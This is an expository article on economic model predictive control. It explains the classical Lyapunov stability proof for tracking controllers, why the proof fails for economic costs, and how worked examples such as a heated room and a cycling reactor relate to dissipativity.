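# Economic model predictive control: why minimising an economic cost need not produce a stable controller

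## Background: predictive control, stability and the proof for set-point tracking

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a mathematical model of a system to plan control actions a short way into the future, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the system's new state. Propoi proposed a version in 1963, and Lee and Markus described the idea in a 1967 book on optimal control. Petrochemical plants began to use it in the 1970s. In their standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) refer to thousands of applications to problems with hard limits, such as the maximum opening of a valve.

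Classical model predictive control (MPC) steers a system to a chosen operating point and holds it there. Economic MPC, a newer form, is given no operating point and instead minimises the operator's costs, such as energy, raw material and lost product. Engineers can prove that a system under classical MPC settles, but the same proof does not work for economic MPC. Some economic controllers make the system cycle or wander even though every plan they compute is optimal. Understanding why requires the classical proof and a few terms.

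### A heated room

Consider a single room on a cold day, with the outside air at a steady 5 °C. Building climate control suits economic MPC because its goal largely concerns energy use rather than any particular temperature, as Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023) point out in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*.

The state x is the information one needs now in order to predict what comes next. For the room, the indoor temperature will do. The input u is the quantity that the controller sets, here the heat delivered over the coming hour in kilowatt-hours. The dynamics are the rule x+ = f(x,u) that gives the next state x+ from the present state and input. Suppose that the room loses a tenth of its temperature gap to the outside each hour, and that each kilowatt-hour warms it by half a degree:

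x+ = x + 0.1(5 − x) + 0.5u

Constraints are limits that the state and the input must satisfy at every step. The occupants accept anything from 19 to 23 °C, and the heater can deliver between 0 and 5 kWh in an hour. The stage cost ℓ(x,u) is the cost of one step, and an owner who cares only about the energy bill would set ℓ(x,u) = u. The average cost is the mean stage cost over a long run.

A steady state is a pair (xₛ,uₛ) at which the state does not change, so xₛ = f(xₛ,uₛ). In the room, the heater must exactly replace the heat that escapes, so u = 0.2(x − 5). Holding 23 °C takes 3.6 kWh an hour and holding 19 °C takes 2.8. The optimal steady state is the one with the lowest economic cost within the constraints, which here is 19 °C with 2.8 kWh an hour.

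### The control loop

A predictive controller repeats four operations.

1. It measures the current state x, or estimates it from sensor readings.
2. It searches for a sequence of N inputs, u(0) to u(N−1), that keeps the predicted path within the constraints and makes the total cost J as small as possible.
3. It applies u(0) to the real system and throws the rest of the plan away.
4. One step later it measures again and solves the same problem from the new state, with the end of the plan now one step further off.

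The total cost that the search minimises is

J = ℓ(x(0),u(0)) + ℓ(x(1),u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1),u(N−1)) + F(x(N)), with x(0) = x

The horizon is N, and the terminal cost F is an added cost that depends on where the plan ends. Many designs also impose a terminal constraint, which requires x(N) to lie in a terminal set S. Both are ways to account for the future beyond the horizon. Let V(x) be the optimal value, the smallest total cost attainable from x, and let κ(x) be the first input of the plan that attains it. The closed loop, which is the system as it runs under the policy κ, obeys x+ = f(x,κ(x)).

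In principle, dynamic programming can compute κ for every state in advance by working backwards from the end of the horizon. But the amount of computation grows so fast with the number of state variables that this is rarely possible except for small problems. MPC avoids this by computing κ(x) only at the states the system visits.

Because the controller discards the rest of each plan and the end of the horizon keeps moving forward, the path that the system follows need not match any of the plans, and it need not be optimal even if every plan is. Consider the system x+ = 2x + u, whose state doubles at every step when u = 0. Let the stage cost be x² + u², the horizon a single step, and the terminal cost zero. No choice of u can alter the present x, so the optimal plan is always u = 0, and the state grows without bound from any nonzero initial value. The stage cost is a classical set-point cost,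 so the instability does not come from an economic objective. It arises because the horizon is too short and no terminal cost penalises the state in which the plan ends.

### What stability means

A steady state xₛ is asymptotically stable if the closed loop has two properties. First, for any tolerance, the state stays within that tolerance of xₛ if it starts close enough. Second, the distance |x − xₛ| shrinks to zero over time. Neither property implies the other. A frictionless pendulum given a small push stays near its resting point but never settles there, and a system can move far from xₛ after a tiny push and still eventually converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to xₛ.

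Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl adopt a somewhat stricter definition, in which every path must satisfy the same bound, which grows with the initial distance and decays to zero over time. The two definitions agree when the closed loop is continuous, but MPC policies can be discontinuous. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives an example with two state variables, where the input adds u to one and u³ to the other. The input has to be negative when both variables are positive, and positive when both are negative. A continuous policy would have to pass through u = 0 somewhere in between, and the system would stay there. So every policy that stabilises this system is discontinuous, including the one found by MPC.

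Stability is distinct from both optimality and constraint satisfaction. The doubling system was not stable even though its plans were optimal. A thermostat that holds the room at 23 °C is stable but wasteful. A controller that let the room drift up and down between 20 and 22 °C all winter would satisfy the constraints, but no temperature would be asymptotically stable under it. Köhler and colleagues therefore list feasibility, constraint satisfaction, stability and a bound on cost as separate conclusions of their version of the tracking theorem.

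Stability also does not guarantee safety in the ordinary sense. A chemical reactor can settle reliably at a temperature that slowly ruins the vessel, unless the constraints rule that temperature out. Most of the theorems also assume that the model is exact. Rawlings and colleagues therefore speak of nominal stability, and warn that model errors or disturbances may move the state to a point where the planning problem has no solution.

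To prove stability one hardly ever traces the paths. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a function W of the state that is zero at the steady state, positive elsewhere, and falls along every closed-loop path. In precise form, there must be functions a, b and c, each zero at zero and growing without bound, such that

a(|x − xₛ|) ≤ W(x) ≤ b(|x − xₛ|)

W(x+) ≤ W(x) − c(|x − xₛ|)

W starts at a finite value and never goes below zero, so its decreases cannot add up to more than that value. They must therefore shrink to zero, and since each is at least c(|x − xₛ|), the distance |x − xₛ| also converges to zero. The upper and lower bounds on W ensure that a system that starts close to xₛ stays close. Because W never rises, a(|x − xₛ|) is always at most the starting value of W, which is itself at most b evaluated at the starting distance. The idea is modelled on a mechanical system with friction,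 which loses its stored energy until it comes to rest.

### Two layers, and the case for one

Most process plants keep economics and control apart. An upper layer, which engineers call real-time optimisation, calculates the cheapest steady state from a model of the plant, often on a slower time scale than the controller's. It hands the result down as a set point. A lower layer then uses tracking MPC to reach the set point and stay there, with a stage cost such as

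ℓ(x,u) = q|x − xₛ|² + r|u − uₛ|², where q and r are positive weights

Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe this as the control pyramid. They trace the idea to Morari and colleagues, who wrote in 1980 that their main aim was to "translate the economic objective into process control objectives". In the pyramid, economic cost affects only the choice of steady state. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012), in *On Average Performance and Stability of Economic Model Predictive Control*, also start from the observation that plants usually optimise their operating cost only by choosing the cheapest feasible steady state.

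*Economic Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, 2022) lists four practical faults in this two-layer arrangement. The two layers may use inconsistent models. The lower layer often uses a linear model, which engineers must refit when the set point changes. The design assumes a clear split between slow economics and fast control, which the plant may not have. The lower layer, which makes the moment-to-moment decisions, has no information about costs.

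The heated room illustrates the last of these. Suppose it starts the day at 23 °C with a set point of 19 °C. It is sensible to switch the heater off and let the room cool, which costs nothing. But a tracking cost of the form above, with r = 1, adds (0 − 2.8)² = 7.84 for each hour the heater is off, because zero is far from the steady heating rate of 2.8. More generally, a plant manager would like to return quickly from the unprofitable side of a set point and stay longer on the profitable side, and a symmetrical penalty on distance cannot represent that preference.

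Rawlings presents a simulation of a building with two chillers, a storage tank for cooling, and electricity prices that vary over the day. Two controllers start from the same state, and both have the best repeating daily schedule to work with. The one that tracks the schedule incurs a cost of 167.43. The other minimises cost directly, using the schedule only as an end point for its plans, and incurs 161.51, about 3.5 per cent less. This result comes from one simulated day and one starting state. Stanford University's central heating and cooling plant has run on an economic optimiser since December 2015, cutting operating costs by a further 10 to 15 per cent compared with the best team of trained human operators. This is good evidence for optimisation by computer, but little evidence for the advantage of one layer over two.

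Rawlings also gives the case against strongly unsteady operation, which much equipment is not built for and operators dislike. Anyone who merges the layers therefore wants to know whether the merged controller will settle.

Process engineers had been working on the merged problem as "dynamic real-time optimisation" since at least 2007, before the term "economic model predictive control" appeared. Faulwasser and colleagues credit that term to a 2011 paper by Amrit and co-workers and to the 2012 paper by Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings. *A Lyapunov Function for Economic Optimizing Model Predictive Control* (Diehl, Amrit and Rawlings, 2011), whose title uses a closely related phrase, begins with the classical stability proof, in which one chooses a steady state, penalises deviation from it, and shows that the optimal value is a Lyapunov function.

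### Why a tracking controller settles

The early industrial papers on MPC left stability an open question. In 1988 Keerthi and Gilbert showed that, for nonlinear systems with constraints, requiring every plan to end exactly at the set point is enough for stability. In an influential 1998 paper, Chen and Allgöwer replaced the single end point with a small region and a terminal cost. A review by Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert in 2000 reduced the many proofs to a short list of conditions. The argument below is the one Rawlings and colleagues now teach.

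The technical conditions are that the functions f, ℓ and F are continuous, the constraint sets are closed, and the inputs are bounded. Together they guarantee that a best plan exists whenever any plan does. The stability proof depends mainly on two further conditions.

The positivity condition concerns the stage cost. It is zero at the set point, ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) = 0, and everywhere else it is at least some increasing function of the distance:

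ℓ(x,u) ≥ a(|x − xₛ|)

The terminal condition concerns the end of the plan. From every state x in the terminal set S there is an admissible input h(x) that keeps the system in S and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost:

F(f(x,h(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x,h(x))

In addition F is never negative, F(xₛ) = 0, and S contains a neighbourhood of xₛ.

The terminal condition makes F(x) an upper bound on the remaining cost from any state x in S. When the known policy h is applied repeatedly from x, F falls at each step by at least that step's stage cost, so the stage costs add up to no more than F(x). In the doubling example F was zero, so the plan left out the nonzero cost of bringing the state back.

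**The shifted plan is feasible.** Suppose that the optimal plan from x is u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1), and that it leads through the states x, x(1), …, x(N), with x(N) in S. The controller applies u(0). Because the model is exact, the system arrives at x(1), just as predicted. Now consider the plan that consists of the old one without its first input, followed by the terminal input:

u(1), u(2), …, u(N−1), h(x(N))

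The new plan's early states and inputs come from the old plan, so they respect the constraints. By the terminal condition, its last input is admissible and keeps the system in S. At least one plan from x(1) therefore satisfies all the constraints, so the controller will find a solution at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. It ensures that the closed loop never breaks a constraint, provided that the first planning problem has a solution.

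**The optimal value falls by at least the stage cost.** The shifted plan has almost the same cost as the old one. It no longer pays the first stage cost ℓ(x,κ(x)), nor the old terminal cost F(x(N)). It pays instead for one more step at the far end, and for a new end point. Its total is

V(x) − ℓ(x,κ(x)) + [ ℓ(x(N),h(x(N))) + F(f(x(N),h(x(N)))) − F(x(N)) ]

The terminal condition makes the bracket zero or negative. The controller may well find something better than the shifted plan when it solves the problem again at x+ = x(1), and it cannot do worse. Hence

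V(x+) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x,κ(x))

The proof so far does not depend on the stage cost being positive. Its comparison of one plan with another holds for stage costs of either sign.

**A falling cost becomes a shrinking distance.** This is the step to mark. The inequality above subtracts ℓ(x,κ(x)) from V, and to conclude that V actually goes down one has to know that ℓ is positive. The positivity condition supplies this, and gives

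V(x+) ≤ V(x) − a(|x − xₛ|)

The same condition gives the lower bound required of a Lyapunov function. V(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the first is at least a(|x − xₛ|), so V(x) is too.

**The optimal value is small near the set point.** The remaining step is the upper bound. From any x in S, the controller could follow h for all N steps, and the stage costs plus F at the final state would total at most F(x). So V(x) ≤ F(x) in S, and F is continuous and zero at xₛ. Extending the bound from S to every state with a feasible plan relies on V being finite on bounded regions. Rawlings remarks that this is the most involved part of the proof, and that the research literature has been confused about what it requires. If S is the single point xₛ, it has no interior and the argument does not apply. One must then assume directly that the cost of reaching xₛ in N steps shrinks to zero as the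 starting state approaches xₛ.

V therefore has all three properties of a Lyapunov function, so the set point is asymptotically stable. Its region of attraction is the set of all states from which a feasible plan exists. Adding up the decreases in V also gives a bound that Köhler and colleagues include in their statement of the theorem: the closed loop's total stage cost over all time is at most V(x(0)), the optimal value at the first step.

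Adding the terminal cost F(x) = 5x² stabilises the doubling system, with the horizon still one step and the stage cost still x² + u². The terminal condition holds because the input h(x) = −2x takes the state to zero at a stage cost of exactly 5x². The controller now minimises u² + 5(2x + u)² and chooses u = −5x/3, which gives x+ = x/3 and the optimal value V(x) = 13x²/3. From a start at 9, the state goes to 3 and then to 1, while V goes from 351 to 39 to 4⅓. In the first step V falls by 312, slightly more than the stage cost of 306, which is the minimum fall the theorem guarantees.

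For larger systems, the usual method is to approximate the dynamics near the set point with a linear model, solve the well-understood linear problem, and use its quadratic cost, slightly enlarged, as F. The terminal set is then a region around the set point small enough for the approximation to hold.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, even for tracking. Rawlings works through the system x+ = x + u with inputs between −1 and 1, a horizon of two steps, stage cost ½(x² + u²) and terminal cost ½x². The terminal condition reduces to (x + u)² + u² ≤ 0, which holds only when x and u are both zero, so the theorem does not apply. Yet the controller is u = −3x/5, cut off at −1 and 1, and it brings the state to zero from any starting point.

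### What an economic stage cost takes away

Now give the controller an economic stage cost, and change as little else as possible. Let every plan end exactly at the optimal steady state, so that S is the single point xₛ, F is zero and the terminal input is uₛ. The shifted plan is the old one without its first input and with uₛ at the end. It is feasible for the same reason as before. The comparison of costs also goes through, except that the additional step at the far end now costs ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), which need not be zero:

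V(x+) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x,κ(x)) + ℓ(xₛ,uₛ)

The tracking proof next uses the fact that ℓ is positive away from the set point. With an economic cost, the corresponding difference ℓ(x,κ(x)) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) can have either sign. Subtracting the constant ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) from the stage cost makes it zero at the steady state without changing any plan, but the shifted cost can still be negative elsewhere. In tracking, the set point minimises the stage cost over all admissible pairs of state and input, whereas the optimal steady state minimises it only over pairs at which the system stays put. The system may therefore be able to pass through other pairs with a lower cost.

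The heated room has such pairs, since every hour with the heater off costs nothing. In this example, the horizon is five hours, each plan ends at 19 °C, and the room starts at 23 °C. The cheapest plan keeps the room as cool as the limits allow at every hour, because a cooler room loses less heat. The closed loop then runs as follows.

| Hour | Temperature (°C) | Heat in the next hour (kWh) | Optimal value V (kWh) |
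|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.00 | 0 | 7.36 |
| 1 | 21.20 | 0 | 10.16 |
| 2 | 19.58 | 1.76 | 12.96 |
| 3 | 19.00 | 2.80 | 14.00 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 2.80 | 14.00 |

V nearly doubles while the room moves steadily towards its optimal steady state, so it cannot serve as a Lyapunov function here. At 23 °C the next five hours cost little because the room still holds heat that was paid for earlier, and they cost more as that heat leaks away. V rises by 2.8 in each of the first two hours, which is exactly ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − ℓ(x,κ(x)).

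If we sum the weaker inequality over many steps and divide by the number of steps, the contribution of V tends to zero, provided the stage cost is bounded below. This still guarantees that the long-run average cost will be no higher than ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), but it does not determine where the state will be.

The room temperature still settles at 19 °C. Let d be its distance above 19 °C. Under this controller the next distance is 0.9d − 1.4, or zero if that is negative, so d shrinks by at least a tenth every hour. This makes d a Lyapunov function, and 19 °C is asymptotically stable for every start within the comfort band. The loss of V as a Lyapunov function therefore rules out one proof of stability but does not make the controller unstable. Similarly, in a two-state linear example in the textbook by Rawlings and colleagues, the economic controller takes a detour through some low-cost steps and then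 comes to rest at the same steady state as the tracking controller.

To show that an economic controller is unstable, one needs an example of a closed loop that fails to settle. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings acknowledge in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC* that such cases exist for nonlinear systems and for nonconvex costs. In moving from tracking to economics, the engineer loses a guarantee that came from the form of the stage cost alone. Stability now depends on the combination of cost and dynamics, and a proof needs a different function in place of V. In the room, the combination favours stability, because the free hours end when the stored heat runs out and replacing that heat costs more than those hours saved.

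## Why the cheapest behaviour need not be a steady state

The heated room settles because switching off the heater yields a saving only once. Other systems can save repeatedly by continuing to change state. For these systems, the cheapest steady state is not the cheapest way to run, so a controller that minimises cost need not hold them there.

### Optimal steady-state operation

A system is optimally operated at steady state if no feasible path has a lower long-run average cost than the best steady state. Müller (2019), in *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control*, puts this precisely. For every path that obeys the dynamics and the constraints for all time,

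lim inf (as T → ∞) of [ℓ(x(0),u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(T),u(T))] / (T + 1) ≥ ℓ(xₛ,uₛ)

The running average of a path may never converge. The limit inferior, written lim inf, is the lowest value that the running average keeps returning to, however long one waits. The definition involves the dynamics, the constraints and the cost, but no controller. Savings that a system can make only a limited number of times do not affect it.

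The heated room satisfies the definition, and the proof takes only a few lines. Solving its dynamics for the heat delivered in an hour gives

u = 2(x+ − x) + 0.2(x − 5)

The first term is the change in the heat stored in the room. Over T hours these changes add up to 2(x(T) − x(0)), which is at least −8 kWh because the comfort band is four degrees wide. The second term replaces the heat that escapes, and it is at least 2.8 kWh because the room may not fall below 19 °C. The average is therefore at least 2.8 − 8/T, which approaches 2.8 kWh as T grows.

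Even a unique best steady state need not be the cheapest behaviour, because it is the best only among steady states. A path that keeps moving may cost less. Finding out whether one does requires either examining infinitely many paths or using an indirect test such as dissipativity, which the next section covers.

### A system that gains by moving

The simplest counterexample has one state and the dynamics x+ = u, so the controller picks the next state directly. Both x and u must lie between −1 and 1. The stage cost is

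ℓ(x,u) = x² − (x − u)²

This is the switching example with ω = 0, which removes the term ωu² from its general form. The first term penalises being away from 0. The second rewards movement, because x − u is the difference between the present state and the next.

At a steady state u equals x, so the movement term is zero and the cost is x². The unique best steady state is therefore 0, with a cost of 0. If the system instead alternates between 1 and −1, each step adds 1 for being away from 0 and subtracts 4 for a move of length 2, giving a cost of −3 per step. No path can average less, because the stage cost equals 2xu − u², which is at least −3 when x and u lie between −1 and 1.

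Making every plan end at the best steady state does not guarantee that the closed loop settles there. For example, a planner with a horizon of two steps and the terminal constraint x(2) = 0 must choose 0 as its second input, and that step costs x(1)² − x(1)² = 0 whatever x(1) is. The plan's total cost is therefore that of its first step, 2xu − u². This is concave in u, so its minimum lies at an end of the permitted range, at −1 if x is positive and at 1 if x is negative. Starting from 0.5, the closed loop runs as follows.

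| Step | State | Planned next two states | Cost of the step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1, 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1, 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1, 0 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | 1, 0 | −3 |

Every plan returns to 0 in its second step, but the controller always discards that step before carrying it out. Every plan is optimal and satisfies the terminal constraint.

Even if the controller starts exactly at 0, it leaves at once, because staying there for two steps costs 0 while a trip to 1 and back costs −1. It doesn't settle with a longer horizon either, because the final return to 0 still costs nothing and each step before it can cost −3 once the system has reached 1 or −1. Only the controller with a one-step horizon settles. Its terminal constraint forces u = 0, so it goes straight to 0 and its average cost is 0, compared with −3 for the others. The guarantee from the previous section, that the long-run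 average cost will be no higher than the cost of the best steady state, holds for all of these controllers.

Zanon, Grüne and Diehl, in *Periodic optimal control, dissipativity and MPC*, analyse a close relative of this system. The dynamics are again x+ = u, and the stage cost is

x⁴ − x³/3 − 2x² + x + (x + u)²

The last term of the cost is smallest when the next state is the opposite of the present one. The best steady state lies near −0.23 and has a cost of about −0.12. Alternating between 1 and −1 has a lower average cost of −1, with costs of −1/3 and −5/3 in turn. When each plan must end at whichever of the two points the cycle should have reached by then, the closed loop converges to the cycle from a start at −3.

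Both examples have linear dynamics, so their behaviour comes from the shape of the cost rather than from nonlinearity in the system. If a linear system runs through a cycle, the average state and average input form a steady state, which is admissible if the constraint set is convex. If the cost is also convex, the cost at this steady state is at most the average cost over the cycle, so no cycle can have a lower average cost than the best steady state. The cost in the switching example is not convex. The two points of the cycle average to 0, where a convex cost would be at most −3, but the actual cost is 0.

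A profitable cycle may even need no control. *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* (2022) presents a linear system with two state variables that oscillates with a period of four steps when the input is zero. One of these oscillations has an average cost of −0.0625, compared with 0 at the best steady state.

### When doing nothing is cheapest

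Optimal control can also make the state diverge instead of following a bounded cycle. An example is the doubling system x+ = 2x + u, which a terminal cost stabilised when the stage cost was x² + u². *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) uses the stage cost u², which penalises control effort and ignores the state. Without bounds on the state, u = 0 is optimal over every horizon, including an infinite one, because its total cost is 0 and a sum of squares cannot be negative. A state that starts at 1 then reaches 1,024 after ten steps and passes a million after twenty.

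To stay at x, the controller must apply u = −x at every step, at a cost of x² per step, so the best steady state is again unique, at x = 0. This time no path has a lower average cost, since the stage cost is never negative. The doubling system is therefore optimally operated at steady state by the definition above, yet it diverges. The diverging path also has an average cost of 0, so minimising the average cost does not favour staying at 0.

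For this reason theorists also use a stricter property. Müller describes it loosely as requiring every other path either to have a strictly worse average or to come close to the best steady state often enough. The runaway path does neither. Harmless states can also tie with each other. In another example by Zanon and colleagues, the dynamics are x+ = −x + u and the stage cost depends only on x, with two equally low points near 1.58 and −1.58. An optimal controller may keep the system at either point or make it jump between them, since the cost is the same.

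Grüne then restricts the state to between −2 and 2 and the input to between −3 and 3. Applying no input would now eventually break these limits, and the control effort needed to avoid that is smallest near 0. If each plan must also end at 0, the closed loop converges to 0. For a three-step horizon and a start at 1, the optimal plan passes through 0.476 and 0.190 before reaching 0. Because the controller replans at each step, the state actually follows 0.476, 0.227, 0.108 and so on. Its distance from 0 shrinks by more than half at each step but never reaches zero.

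In the doubling system, the terminal constraint would stop the runaway even without the limits on the state, because moving away from 0 first only makes it harder to end there. The same kind of constraint had no such effect in the switching example, where a detour lowers the total cost. The constraint does increase the control cost in the doubling system, to a total of about 3 from a start at 1, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

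Stage costs that depend only on the input also occur in practice. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (Arastou, Wang and Weyer, 2026) gives the example of a water distribution network, where the operator may want to minimise pumping energy. Its simplest illustration is the system x+ = x + u with stage cost u², where the controller can hold the state at any level at no cost by setting u = 0. The state does not diverge, but the stage cost does not favour any level, so if a disturbance moved the state to a new level, the controller would leave it there.

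### A chemical reactor that does not settle

These small systems were built to make a point, and one may doubt that real equipment behaves like them. A better test is a reactor model that Bailey and others published in 1971 and that Faulwasser and colleagues recompute in their 2018 survey. A substance R flows continuously into a stirred tank, where it turns either into the desired product P₁ or into the waste product P₂. The state consists of the concentration of R, x₁, the concentration of P₁, x₂, and the temperature, x₃. The input u is related to the heat flow through the cooling jacket. All quantities are dimensionless. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the model is

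ẋ₁ = 1 − r₁ − x₁

ẋ₂ = r₂ − x₂

ẋ₃ = u − x₃

Here r₂ = 10⁴x₁²e^(−1/x₃) is the rate at which R becomes P₁, and r₁ = r₂ + 400x₁e^(−0.55/x₃) is the total rate at which R is used up. None of the three state variables may be negative, and u must lie between 0.049 and 0.449. The goal is to make as much P₁ as possible, so the cost is −x₂.

The best steady state has x₁ = 0.0832, x₂ = 0.0846 and x₃ = 0.1491, so it scores −0.0846. Faulwasser and colleagues gave the controller a horizon of 50 steps of 0.1 time units each and required every plan to end exactly at this steady state. The closed loop did not converge to it within the 20 time units they plotted.

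To test whether the steady state was the best the reactor could do, they then searched for the path with the highest average x₂ among those that return to their starting point after 5 to 20 time units. The best path found has a period of 11.444 and an average cost of −0.09543, about 13 per cent better than the best steady state. This result is for the computed cycle, not the controller, which plans only 5 time units ahead, less than half the cycle's period. But one better path is enough to show that the reactor is not optimally operated at steady state.

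The rate equations suggest why cycling helps. The ratio of the rate of P₁ to the rate of P₂ is 25x₁e^(−0.45/x₃), which rises with both the concentration of R and the temperature. At the best steady state this ratio is about 0.1, so only some 9 per cent of the R that reacts becomes P₁. A permanently hot reactor uses up its R and cannot keep the concentration high, but a cycling reactor can stay cool while R builds up and then heat up to convert a larger share of it to P₁.

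The size of the gain varies. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) reports 5 per cent more production than steady-state operation for a stirred-tank reactor whose cost is also −x₂. The increase was 2.8 per cent when a penalty on changing the input applied intermittently during the run. For part of that run, steady-state operation was optimal, and the controller moved towards the steady state.

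### Is the controller wrong, or the demand for rest?

These results can be read as a defence of the controller, since its task was to minimise a cost and in the switching example it does so perfectly. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, argue that when the aim is economic, the best path is the one that minimises the cost within the system's limits, whether or not it is stable. Steering the system to a steady state can then be counterproductive, though they add that problems where settling is optimal are a very important class. Köhler and colleagues likewise say that stability is not their primary goal in economic MPC, and prove bounds on the average cost instead. They list heating systems, water networks and power-generating kites among the applications where settling at a steady state is not wanted. For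 heating, this is largely because weather, occupancy and prices change from hour to hour. The reactor is a more surprising case because its best operation varies even when outside conditions are constant.

Contrary to this defence, the bound on the average cost does not guarantee that a controller which never settles has found something better. Without a suitable terminal constraint, the controller may even miss a good cycle. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) gives an example in which the best behaviour is a two-step cycle with an average cost of 0.75. A planner that weighs all steps equally converges to this cycle if its horizon is an even number of steps, but not if the number is odd.

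Whether the horizon is odd or even can determine whether the controller ever enters a two-step cycle. Suppose that the steps of the cycle cost 0 and 1.5, that waiting outside costs 1 a step, and that entering also costs 1 and leads to the zero-cost step. With a horizon of three, entering at once costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, while waiting one step and then entering costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because the plan ends before the step that costs 1.5. The controller therefore waits, and since the same calculation applies at every later step, it never enters. With a horizon of two, entering at once costs 1 and waiting costs 2, so it enters. Müller notes that for cycles, convergence is in general guaranteed only if the controller applies a full cycle of inputs before it replans.

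The opposite reading is that the cost function may be incomplete. An economic stage cost reflects someone's choice of what matters, and it may omit wear on valves and heaters, the need for a repeatable product, or the work of supervising a plant that never settles. Rawlings's point that much equipment is not built for strongly unsteady operation supports this reading. Faulwasser and colleagues go further and describe a trade-off between economic operation and "safety, i.e. stability". Equating the two is too simple, since a system can settle in a harmful state, but the doubling system shows why stability can matter for safety. Its state passes a million at no cost, which nobody would accept in practice. A real system would have reached some limit long before then, so the fault lies in a problem description that omits the limit.

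If the omitted need has a price, the same calculation can serve both readings. One cycle of the reactor yields about 0.124 units more product than the best steady state does in the same time (the difference of 0.01083 in average concentration, multiplied by the period of 11.444). If the extra wear and supervision per cycle cost less than that extra product is worth, the reactor should cycle. If they cost more, it should stay at the steady state, and including them in the controller's cost would favour doing so. Faulwasser and colleagues found that a penalty on moving the input away from its steady value makes this reactor settle.

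Repeatability is a weaker reason than wear for preferring a steady state, because a cycle can be repeatable too. Zanon and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a controller can make the best cycle asymptotically stable, so that the system returns to it after a disturbance. The cost of supervision is harder to estimate. Staff can treat any movement in a plant at steady state as a sign that something has gone wrong, but to recognise a fault in a cycling plant they must know where in its cycle it should be.

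Some designers therefore make the system settle at a steady state and accept the loss. The controllers in *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* bring the oscillating linear system to its steady state, at a loss of 0.0625 per step. For systems with many equally cheap steady states, Arastou and colleagues alter the stage cost to make one chosen state asymptotically stable, and report only a slight loss of performance.

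## Dissipativity: the condition under which economic optimisation settles

In the heated room, the controller can save only until the stored heat runs out, but in the switching example with ω = 0 it can keep saving indefinitely. A system is dissipative when some function of its state limits the savings as stored heat does in the room. Strict dissipativity is enough to prove that an economic controller settles.

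### The dissipation inequality

A system with a given stage cost is dissipative if there is a function λ of the state, with a lower bound, such that

λ(f(x,u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ)

for every admissible state x and input u, where (xₛ,uₛ) is the optimal steady state. This is the dissipation inequality, and λ is the storage function. The right-hand side, known as the supply rate, is the cost of the step in excess of the steady-state cost. When it is positive, the store may grow by up to that amount. When it is negative, the step has made a saving, and the store must shrink by at least as much. Since λ has a lower bound, the savings along any path from x can never add up to more than λ(x) minus that bound.

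Strict dissipativity adds a margin:

λ(f(x,u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − α(|x − xₛ|)

Here α is zero at zero and grows without bound. Every step that starts away from the steady state now dissipates a positive amount, which grows with the distance from that state.

In the room, the storage function is the heat itself. Each degree above 19 °C holds 2 kWh, so let λ(x) = 2(x − 19). The formula for the heat delivered in an hour, u = 2(x+ − x) + 0.2(x − 5), then becomes

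u − 2.8 = λ(x+) − λ(x) + 0.2(x − 19)

The last term is the extra heat that leaks out because the room is warmer than it needs to be. This heat is the margin that makes the room strictly dissipative. At 23 °C the store holds 8 kWh.

The vocabulary comes from physics. Jan Willems, a systems theorist, introduced dissipative systems in 1972, and his *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (2007) illustrates them with an electrical circuit. The supply is the electrical power entering through the terminals, the storage is the energy held in the capacitor and the inductor, and the resistors turn the difference into heat. If nothing flows in or out, the stored energy cannot rise, so it behaves like a Lyapunov function. Willems therefore presents dissipativity as extending Lyapunov's method to systems that exchange something with their surroundings.

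Strictness matters in economic MPC, though it hardly did before, because the supply is a cost that the engineer cannot adjust to suit the proof. Grüne, in *Why does strict dissipativity help in model predictive control?*, points out that in older work the exact form of the supply often did not matter, so one could add the margin to it and make any dissipative system strictly dissipative.

### Why no path can beat the steady state

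Dissipativity implies that the system is optimally operated at steady state. To prove it, add up the dissipation inequality over the first T steps of any admissible path. Each intermediate value of λ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

λ(x(T)) − λ(x(0)) ≤ ℓ(x(0),u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(T−1),u(T−1)) − Tℓ(xₛ,uₛ)

We then divide both sides by T. Because λ(x(0)) is fixed and λ(x(T)) is bounded below, the left-hand side is at least a constant divided by T, which tends to zero as T grows. The long-run average cost of the path is therefore at least ℓ(xₛ,uₛ). Angeli and colleagues published this result in 2012.

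If the path is a cycle, λ returns to its starting value and cancels out of the sum. Therefore, if any cycle has a lower average cost than the best steady state, no storage function exists. The reactor from the previous section has such a cycle, so it is not dissipative.

A natural candidate for λ is the available storage, the largest total saving, relative to the steady-state cost, that any path from x can make over any number of steps. Müller, Grüne and Allgöwer explain in *On the role of dissipativity in economic model predictive control* that a system is dissipative exactly when this quantity is finite for every state from which the system can keep within its constraints. In the switching example with ω = 0, it is infinite. In the room at 23 °C, it is 6.64 kWh, which the owner saves by leaving the heater off until the room is about to fall below 19 °C. The other 1.36 kWh of the 8 kWh stored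 leaks away as the room cools.

### Rotating the cost

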